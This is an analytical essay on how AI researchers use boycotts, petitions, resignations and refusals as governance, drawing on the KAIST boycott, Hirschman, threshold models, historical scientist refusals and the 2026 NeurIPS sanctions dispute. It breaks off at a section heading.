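# Peer Pressure and Reputational Sanctions as Governance in AI Research

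## What is peer pressure as a form of governance, and what gives it force?

In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

The researchers had no authority over the university, but they could publicly withhold their cooperation. This is an example of peer pressure as a form of governance, in which colleagues, employees or fellow researchers try to constrain a piece of work by means other than law, contract or management authority. AI researchers have used petitions, walkouts, boycotts, resignations and open criticism against universities, governments, their employers and one another. Many of the disputes concern frontier companies, which develop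 the most capable AI models.

A regulator can fine a company and a manager can cancel a project because each has a recognised right to decide, which peers lack. A formal union is closer to peer pressure because it also consists of employees, but it bargains under a statute that protects its members. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* that American labour law excludes independent contractors, supervisors and "managerial" employees, and therefore many professionals. A senior researcher who runs a team may well fall outside that protection. Whistleblowing to a regulator also begins with a worried employee, but the state imposes any consequences for the company.

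Real disputes mix these categories. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, built an archive of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. They found 25 that involved AI, ten of them protests against particular corporate contracts. Their count includes a lawsuit by British Uber drivers over the algorithm that fired them, which is law rather than peer pressure. Still, their account of how a dispute starts fits most cases. Workers identify a harm, management decides whether it counts and what to do about it, and workers who disagree act together to reopen the decision. They argue that they should have a say because the system governs them, they built it, or they have close knowledge of it.

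### The instruments, and who pays for them

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways people can respond when a firm, organisation or country they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it through complaint, petition or protest (voice). AI researchers also use refusal and reputational sanctions. Refusal means declining to do, review, fund, publish or join a piece of work while staying in the field. Reputational sanctions lower someone's standing among people whose opinion, labour or cooperation that person needs.

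Voice takes up management time, causes the employer some embarrassment if the complaint gets out, and makes the employer less sure what the staff will do next. The speaker risks retaliation, meaning punishment for having applied pressure or raised a concern. Retaliation against one person can also have a chilling effect, where others keep quiet because they fear the same treatment.

When an employee leaves in protest, the employer has to find a replacement and loses whatever only that person knew, sometimes to a rival. The employee gives up a salary and a say in the company's internal debates. Some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, so outsiders see them leave without learning why. Even when the person is free to talk, leaving is a crude signal. As Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* observes,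 the person may have had a complaint or may just have moved to another town.

Refusal delays the project or leaves it with a weaker team, and it harms the refuser if a manager insists. Its weakness is displacement, which happens when the refused work moves to another person, company or country willing to do it. If someone equally good takes over the next morning, the refusal has delayed the project by a day.

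A reputational sanction falls on a named person or organisation, and how much it hurts depends on whose support they need. Belfield contrasts Google, which relies on the public using its services, with Palantir, a software company that relies on a smaller number of large clients. Managers weigh a reported harm against profit, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that ethics and profit may favour the same decision if the harm seems likely to damage the firm's reputation enough to threaten future earnings. The signatories of the KAIST boycott refused to collaborate with the university, and by announcing this they also put its reputation at risk.

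### Why easy exit can weaken voice

Hirschman was interested in cases where the freedom to leave did not help dissatisfied people, such as public schools and the Nigerian railways. The customers who cared most about quality left, which did not force any improvement and removed the people who would have complained most effectively. Voice, in Hirschman's phrase, was "fatally weakened". He saw something similar in social mobility. An upper class that admits the most talented people from below may rule more securely than one that keeps them out.

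A company can lose its critics if the researchers most worried about a project are also the ones who can most easily find another job. After they leave, the project continues with less internal opposition.

Loyalty, the willingness to stay with a group in spite of one's criticisms of it, keeps people there long enough to argue. But staying in a bad enough group makes a person complicit. Hirschman also thought that loyalty delays complaint. Writing about immigrants to the United States, he suggested that people who have sacrificed a lot to get in put off admitting their doubts, then use voice with unusual force once they can no longer suppress them. The same may plausibly be true of a researcher who spent ten years getting into a leading laboratory, though this is a guess.

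Most of the power that observers have attributed to AI researchers comes from threatening to leave rather than from leaving. A researcher who makes this threat still works for the organization and has given management a reason to listen.

### Researchers as experts, as workers and as a veto

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed activism from 2013 to 2019 by AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, and asked what explained its successes. He tried two main explanations and added a third in an appendix.

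On the first, AI researchers are an epistemic community: a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them authority on policy questions in their field. The idea comes from the study of international relations. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviews its standard cases, among them a group of American arms-control experts whose ideas helped to produce the regime around the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Belfield takes from Cross five conditions that make such a network persuasive:

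1. The issue is uncertain and in the public eye.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has "policy field coherence", meaning respected numbers, technical systems as its subject, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts get in early, or while the question is still a technocratic one.
5. They have credibility, and they are more united and more certain than their competitors.

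Belfield judged that AI researchers did fairly well on all five. The issue was new and complicated, and company heads and ministers took their calls. They had figures on how often machine-learning systems made mistakes, but nobody had figures on the humanitarian harm of autonomous weapons that no army had yet deployed. He thought this gap would limit the case for a ban. The researchers' campaigning in 2015 shaped the terms on which governments later wrote their AI strategies. He expected their advantage to shrink as positions hardened and the subject became more political. He also thought that those who wanted an accommodation with the armed forces might be the more united side.

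This explanation has a difficulty that Belfield does not press. According to Cross, an epistemic community has authority because its policy goals follow from what its members know. A group that acts on shared values is instead an advocacy network. A researcher who reports that a system makes more errors on some groups of people speaks as an expert. A researcher who holds that nobody should build autonomous weapons may be right, but officials can point out that a doctorate in machine learning does not settle the matter. It is also doubtful that people working on AI form a single community. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan treat AI ethicists, who study these systems for possible harms, as an epistemic community separate from the engineers.

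The other main explanation is that researchers have bargaining power as employees. Bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side if the two fail to agree, and to withstand one's own. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five economic factors that determine each side's bargaining power, and Belfield applied them to AI staff.

| Factor | In an ordinary strike | Belfield on AI staff in 2020 |
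|---|---|---|
| The product | An employer that can stockpile goods can wait; one with perishable goods cannot | Services need constant upkeep, and consumer companies fear public opinion (helps staff) |
| Technology of production | The employer can carry on if managers or unskilled replacements can do the work | The work needs high skill, and a skeleton crew cannot do it (helps staff) |
| Economic conditions | Strong demand for the product and few replacement workers help the strikers | High salaries show that demand for AI staff exceeds supply (helps staff) |
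| Structure of bargaining | A large union can outlast a small employer, and the reverse | Few employees belong to unions, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements (helps employers) |
| Commitment | The strike fails if workers cross the picket line | In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers (helps staff) |

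These models fit decently but not perfectly. Economists built them for wage disputes, in which the two sides can meet in the middle, and that is harder when the dispute is over whether to sell software to an army. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis themselves call the models caricatures. An open letter also leaves the service running, so its force lies in what the signatories might do next, which management has to guess. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's main conclusion is that information technology has weakened unions in the United States and Japan, because employers can now send work to subcontractors anywhere. AI researchers looked like an exception because so few other people could do their work.

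Belfield's appendix borrows from political science the idea of a veto player, an individual or group whose agreement is necessary for any change in the status quo. In 2018 and 2019, the American government and some company managers wanted much wider collaboration on military AI. Belfield writes that they seem to have thought the decision involved only the two of them. A large group of employees disagreed, which made them a third veto player. According to this theory, a veto is more likely to hold when there are more veto players, their positions are far apart, and each player is united. Belfield found that the positions were far apart and the employees were fairly united, though there were few players.

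The comparison with a parliament's upper house explains why staff pressure is better at stopping things than at starting them. However, an upper house has its veto by law, whatever its members do, while employees have one only as long as the company cannot do the work without them and the government cannot buy it from somebody else.

### Scarce talent

All of this depends on the shortage of AI researchers in the late 2010s, when companies wanted more of them than there were. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, advised researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet", arguing that there were not enough of them to go around. Belfield quotes estimates of the worldwide talent pool that range from about 22,400 people to 300,000, which mostly reflects how loosely people used the term. Pay is better evidence of the shortage. The New York Times reported in 2018 that specialists with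 little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year.

When workers are scarce, they have more bargaining power, because their employer loses more if they leave and they lose less, since other companies are hiring. To use invented figures, suppose a contract would earn a company $5 million, but 30 employees would resign over it. If each employee costs $300,000 to replace, including recruitment and delay, the resignations would cost $9 million and the company should drop the contract. If each costs $50,000 to replace, the resignations would cost $1.5 million and the contract would be worth taking, even though the same 30 people object just as strongly.

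The power therefore belongs only to those AI workers who are hard to replace. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, has stressed the gap between a researcher with a doctorate and a contractor doing piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The contractor's objections may be just as well founded, but the company can ignore them with little consequence.

Hirschman's problem recurs here because a shortage of talent makes a threat to resign believable but also makes resigning easy. The most dissatisfied researchers are therefore likely to have influence for a while and then leave. Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow and left open whether demand would grow faster.

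### Why people who agree stay silent

Bargaining power is no use to people who don't act together, and people can fail to act together even when nearly all of them want the same thing. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, joining begins to do the person more good than harm, so people with more to lose have higher thresholds. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

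His example was a riot, but an open letter works the same way. If 100 employees each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs first. The person with threshold 1 sees one name and signs, the person with threshold 2 sees two names and signs, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If the employee who needed to see one name instead needs to see two, the first person still signs, but nobody else will sign after seeing only one name, so the letter ends with one signature. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would describe the first company as in revolt and the second as having one malcontent, even though the two workforces hold the same opinions by any ordinary measure.

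Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have signed by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and signing stops at the first level where F(r) = r. The changed company has two such levels, 1 signature and 100. A letter that starts with no signatures stops at the lower one.

One caution is that Granovetter's model assumes people always act once the count reaches their threshold, and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability that rises as the count nears a person's threshold. At one of the noise levels in their simulations, someone who wants two names and sees one signs about 45% of the time at each step, so a gap of one person no longer reliably stops the letter. They found that a little randomness of this kind made outcomes less fragile, especially in larger groups.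 It could also start a protest in a group with nobody willing to go first, such as 100 people who each have a threshold of 1 and would otherwise wait indefinitely. These results come from simulations, not from observing real groups. Another caution is that employees see the names their own contacts mention and seldom the whole list, so a letter can stall in one office while it spreads in another.

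Under this model, management can stop 98 people from signing the letter by dismissing or frightening one early signatory whom they would have followed. The effect is the same if she resigns in disgust.

It also bears on how organisers collect signatures, although Granovetter was not writing about that. Silent people lack common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each may privately oppose a project without knowing that the person at the next desk does too. A public list of names supplies that knowledge if readers trust the list.

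A list of signatories is more credible if an organiser checks that everyone on it works at the company. Each name then counts in full towards the threshold of signatures that other people need to see before they sign. But management can also act on a checked name, which raises people's thresholds. Anonymity lowers the risk and therefore the thresholds, but the list might then include people who do not work at the company, and managers can reasonably wonder whether someone who will not give a name would ever resign. An organiser can get some of both advantages by having a trusted outsider check employment and publish only the total.

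Conditional signatures address the problem more directly. Each person tells the organiser, "publish my name only if at least this many others sign", and the organiser looks for the largest group whose conditions are all met. In the changed company that group is everyone. Even the person with threshold 99 has 99 others on the list, so the letter is published with 100 names instead of one. The method also works in the company where everybody was waiting for somebody else to begin. It doesn't help a cause that few people support, and employees must trust the organiser with a list that would harm them if it leaked.

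### Judging whether pressure worked

The first question in each case is whether the protesters won a concession, meaning a change of decision in the direction they asked for. A long list of signatures doesn't show that they did, and it can be hard to tell. KAIST, for example, said that it would not work on autonomous weapons, but if it had never meant to, the boycott obtained a clarification without changing any decision.

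The attribution problem is the difficulty of showing that pressure caused a concession. A company that drops a project after a protest may have done so because of cost, a new law, a nervous customer or a technical failure. In 2018, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, after some 3,000 employees had opposed it in a letter. That sequence is consistent with the protest having caused the decision, but does not prove it. Better evidence would be internal documents, testimony from the people who decided, or a similar company that faced no protest and went ahead. The public record is also skewed towards publicized actions. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan could include only actions that a news publication had reported, so their archive would not include a manager quietly shelving a plan after three colleagues object, or a letter that only one person signed.

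The last test is whether the concession is still in force years later, or after the attention has passed, when the company could reverse it with few consequences. Displacement needs a separate check, because a company can fully keep its promise while a competitor does the work instead.

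## What had refusals by scientists achieved before the AI companies existed?

Scientists tried to restrain one another's work long before AI companies existed. Those attempts are over, so we can see what each one changed and whether the change lasted.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and therefore a bomb might be possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from private papers and interviews.

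Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he took it to mean assuming the chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard's first approach to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, was tentative. He wrote on 2 February that he might have to send a cable in some weeks, and that the physicists in New York had not yet decided anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

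The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to delay printing. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a full plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* all agreed to help. Niels Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

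Joliot-Curie decided to publish. His group disliked secrecy on principle, and they feared that if somebody else published first, they would lose money for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They had also seen a press report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced the result. Above all, they did not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they would have found the pact more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. Joliot-Curie later told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

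Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing the crucial experiment, although both assumed they had competitors everywhere. A pact needed only those two groups to agree, but one refusal was enough to defeat it. Szilard argued that Columbia should stay silent anyway, because it could then read Joliot-Curie's results while he could not read Columbia's. His colleagues thought this was hopeless and published.

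In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to write to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart believes Szilard's plan very nearly succeeded. Success would probably have gained months rather than years, because German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves.

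Self-censorship worked better in 1940. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually asked him to do so. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, so they gave up on it and turned to deuterium, which they never got enough of. Weart says publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

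The American government would not organise censorship itself, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists do it. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. The Berkeley physicists had not noticed the connection with bombs, but physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others among a limited number of researchers. For the withheld papers, it offered eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

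Breit needed the agreement of a few editors, who could hold back a paper whatever its author thought. He also wrote as a committee chairman rather than a private individual, while France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. More people probably agreed because of the war than because of Szilard, though Breit had come to agree after long conversations with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner.

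The state later took over the job of restricting publication. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a wartime Office of Censorship screened American periodicals. According to a book review in Inference (2021), the discoverers of plutonium had to wait until after the war to publish the details.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and have a bacterium copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

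- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria

The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about a potential risk and had little data. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

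Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. That is hard to prove, since a secret experiment might leave no trace, but anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The National Library of Medicine puts the number of scientists at 150, and Time's *Doomsday* puts it at 134. The scientists replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, and advised against a few experiments entirely. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. A biologist who ignored them risked losing a grant as well as the goodwill of colleagues. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no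 NIH money, and the NIH relaxed the rules substantially from 1979.

Time compared the moratorium with Szilard's plan of 1939, and both communities were small. However, the people who called for the moratorium were also among those best able to do the experiments. Four of the eleven signatories (Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis) had helped make the new molecules that the letter gave as examples. Szilard, by contrast, had no laboratory of his own and was asking a competitor to give up priority.

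One defector would also have done less damage. Once the French had published their result, Fermi saw no point in further secrecy. If one laboratory had made a risky bacterium in 1974, the others would still have had good reason not to make another, although they might have resented losing the race.

It also helped that the biologists were asking for a delay. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the guidelines as an attempt to let the research go ahead without undue risk, so a biologist who wanted to do these experiments could support the moratorium as a way to get permission. The pause ended within a year, as Berg's group had intended, and the more lasting concession was official review of the experiments. It is unclear whether the pause prevented any harm, because later work suggested the risks were much lower than many people had feared. Berg said in a 1977 interview, quoted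 by Distillations, that the pause had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

### The Star Wars pledge, 1985 and 1986

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", and its managers began offering research grants to universities. In May 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell University, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started a campaign against taking the money. Physicists at the University of Illinois were organising too, and the two groups combined their petitions.

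Signatories promised not to seek or accept SDI funds. They also objected, in wording the American Physical Society reproduces, that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme just when its backers wanted prestigious universities to help win support in Congress.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed (Physics Today, *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments (Los Angeles Times, *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates (Kogut, *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*).

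This refusal was far larger than the biologists', but the programme did not need most of the people who signed. A spokesman for the SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that its university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. If half of those applicants had joined the boycott, the office would still have had five proposals for every one it could fund. The office had an obvious interest in reporting high demand, but Gronlund also conceded that plenty of people were willing to do the work.

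Besides, one of the programme's officials said that very little SDI research was basic research. Much of the expertise was in companies and government laboratories, where staff seldom control who funds them and a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Critics there circulated a separate letter, which asked Congress to limit SDI but did not commit anyone to refuse work.

The pledge's effect on Congress is harder to judge. Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-12* lists what each president requested and what Congress appropriated:

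| Fiscal year | Request ($ billion) | Appropriation ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |

The pledge may well have contributed to the cuts Congress made, but I would not credit it with any particular share of them. Congress granted a smaller share of the administration's request in 1987 and 1988, after the pledge had spread, as one would expect if the boycott had worked. But it had already cut the 1985 request by about a fifth, and in early May 1985, before the petition circulated, a House panel voted to cut $1.2 billion from the 1986 request (Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in 'Star War' Funds Request*). The administration's requests also rose every year up to 1988, and the actual budget never fell during this period. Critics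 in Congress could also draw on other scientific criticism, including a 1987 American Physical Society report that questioned some of the programme's basic assumptions (Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*).

The evidence is better for a small concession at Cornell. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that, because of the campaign, the university required anyone applying for SDI money to state that Cornell did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. This partly addressed the organisers' worry about lending prestige to the programme, but researchers could still take the money.

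Not all physicists wanted a boycott. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, paid for a poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Some critics of the programme also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues.

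The Pentagon could pressure scientists in return. Donald Hicks, its head of research, said in 1986 that critics were free to keep their mouths shut and he was free not to give them money. He was particularly annoyed with computer scientists who took Pentagon funds and doubted SDI's software, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies*. After a senator demanded his resignation, Hicks said that he had expressed a personal view and that the department applied no political test. But the department controlled about three-quarters of federal research money, so even a threat it disowned could have discouraged criticism.

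Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody built the space-based shield. Its technical problems and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the boycott does. Missile-defence research continued under successor agencies, and official funding for 1985 to 2012 totalled $149.5 billion.

### Wiener and Parnas

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the earliest statement of this kind of refusal in computing. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which he declined to send one of his wartime papers to a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company. Wiener did not want to help "irresponsible militarists", though he acknowledged that the researcher could ask the government for the paper.

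David Parnas had no such objection to military work. He was a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. In 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel on the computing that a missile defence would need. Its nine members were each paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He then published the essays in full in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

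His argument starts from the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system described by continuous functions, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. In a program, a small change can produce completely different behavior. Computer hardware also has a vast number of possible states, but its designers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software rarely has this kind of repetition, and a large program has far too many states to check them all.

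Programmers make software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and repairing it when it fails. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Neither method would work for a missile defence, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and a real one would be over before anyone could fix a fault. The attacker could also use unfamiliar decoys and disable parts of the network. Parnas concluded that nobody could have good grounds for relying on the software, even if it happened to be correct.

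This is a strong objection to the shield Reagan had described, which had to be trustworthy the first time anyone used it. It has less force against a partial defence meant to make an attacker less sure of success, and by 1986 an SDI official was telling physicists that the programme had never aimed at perfection. The SDI office also had other advisers. In December 1985 the Eastport Study Group, a panel from industry, government and universities, gave the office's director *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, which recommended a research programme on the same battle-management problem.

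Parnas's resignation did not stop the work, but it got wide coverage in the American, Canadian and European press. That December he told a congressional committee that the country could never trust the software (Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Computer experts had raised similar objections to missile defence in the 1960s, when officials could easily dismiss them as pessimists. The historian Rebecca Slayton argues that their profession had more standing by the 1980s (in a talk covered by R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*). Parnas was also hard to dismiss as a pacifist, since he had worked for the military for years and said he would not object to a defence that could be made to work.

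## Can researchers stop work by refusing to collaborate, review or publish?

When a physicist turned down Star Wars money, the SDI office could fund someone else. Universities, journals and conferences have less choice, because they depend on work that researchers do for one another, often unpaid, such as reviewing papers, editing journals and collaborating across institutions. AI researchers have withheld all three in protest. The evidence that refusal had an effect is strongest for the KAIST boycott and weakest for a 2020 campaign against a paper that the publisher said it had already rejected.

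### KAIST, 2018

In early 2018 KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened a joint research centre for defence and AI. Fortune (2018) cited local news reports that the centre would produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March (Times Higher Education, *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*). He got no answer, so he organised an open letter.

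The signatories worked in 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell (Crowder, 2018). They promised to boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST until its president assured them that the centre "will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

The boycott letter was due out on 4 April. After a journalist called, KAIST denied that it intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons (Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*). Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said he was "saddened" by the boycott and that KAIST had no such intention (IFLScience's *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling for Boycott of South Korean University*). Walsh at first thought this left some questions unanswered, but he consulted the other signatories, who accepted the guarantee, and he called off the boycott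 within days.

The pressure almost certainly caused the statement. KAIST had ignored a private enquiry for about a month, then answered as soon as the matter was about to become public. It is much less clear whether KAIST changed its plans. Finding out would require a list of the centre's projects from before and after the letter, but the signatories called off the boycott without asking for one.

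The demand also gave KAIST a lot of leeway, partly because "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and he doubted that anyone could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission. KAIST could have disagreed, continued working on the submarine and believed it was keeping its word. The signatories also did not ask KAIST to end its partnership with Hanwha, although Walsh regarded the company, which had been blacklisted for making cluster munitions, as a serious warning sign.

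Still, the university president's public assurance has some value, because if evidence of an autonomous weapon emerged later, critics could show that KAIST had broken its promise, and a second boycott would be easier to organise than the first.

Walsh also hoped the boycott would "add urgency" to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which were to begin the following Monday, he told the Future of Life Institute (*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott KAIST*, 2018). There is little sign that it did. Belfield judged two years later that the wider campaign, which began in 2013, had put these weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban.

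### NeurIPS and the sanctions list, 2026

The largest recent boycott concerned NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. On 23 March 2026, the California-registered foundation that runs it published a handbook for authors. The foundation said in the handbook that American law forbade it to provide services, including peer review, to sanctioned institutions, so it could not accept their papers. It linked to a US Treasury search tool to show which institutions it meant.

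The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. Americans may not do any business with "Specially Designated Nationals". A separate list of Chinese companies only bars Americans from trading in those companies' securities. The technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on this securities list, according to a blog analysis, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS appeared to ban these companies too.

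Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, asked Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It demanded that NeurIPS restore equal submission rights to all institutions, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues (Zhan (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). Some researchers who refused to review had no connection with the sanctioned institutions. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not referee any papers that year, calling the policy absurd (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026)).

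NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. The organisers said on the conference home page, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), that the link covered far more than the law required, and they blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. NeurIPS's revised rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes Specially Designated Nationals and anyone affiliated with them, but lets other institutions submit.

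This concession changed the written rule and let companies such as Huawei submit again, but it fell short of the federation's demand for equal rights for all institutions.

NeurIPS had good reason to fear a boycott. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor (The Wire China, *The AI Science Separation*, 2026). The conference received more than 21,500 submissions that year and used over 20,000 reviewers. If it loses submissions, it can accept a larger share of the rest. Losing reviewers is worse, because those who remain must each read more papers or read them less carefully.

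But NeurIPS gave way when the boycott had hardly begun. Some scientists had turned down invitations to help run the review process, but nobody had yet had the chance to withhold a paper, because papers were not due until May. Any effect the boycott had was therefore as a threat.

The organisers' explanation, that they made a mistake and corrected it, is also quite plausible. The part they removed had never been a legal requirement, and they thanked the community for raising the issue. If so, the objections caused the correction, but a few polite emails might have done the same. The speed of the correction suggests that public anger at least led the lawyers to deal with it sooner. Nobody has published the internal discussions that would settle the question.

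Earlier disputes show the limits of this kind of pressure. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many computing journals, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the American government restricted trade with the company. The China Computer Federation protested then too. The blog analysis credits the resolution to the US Commerce Department, which clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. Protesters can persuade a conference to drop restrictions it added by mistake or out of caution, but to remove those the law requires, they have to persuade the government to lift them or get the foundation to move abroad, as some critics of NeurIPS suggested.

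The boycott also proved hard to stop. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, had announced that from 27 March it would not fund scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, and that papers accepted there would not count as representative work in applications for its projects. Three weeks after the apology, CAST still refused to count those papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared doing so would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

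CAST was a funder using its control over money and recognition, so its measures were not really peer pressure. Tan could welcome the new rule the day after she had objected to the old one, but a researcher in Beijing who was equally satisfied with it might still have stayed away because of CAST's measures.

### Replacing a journal

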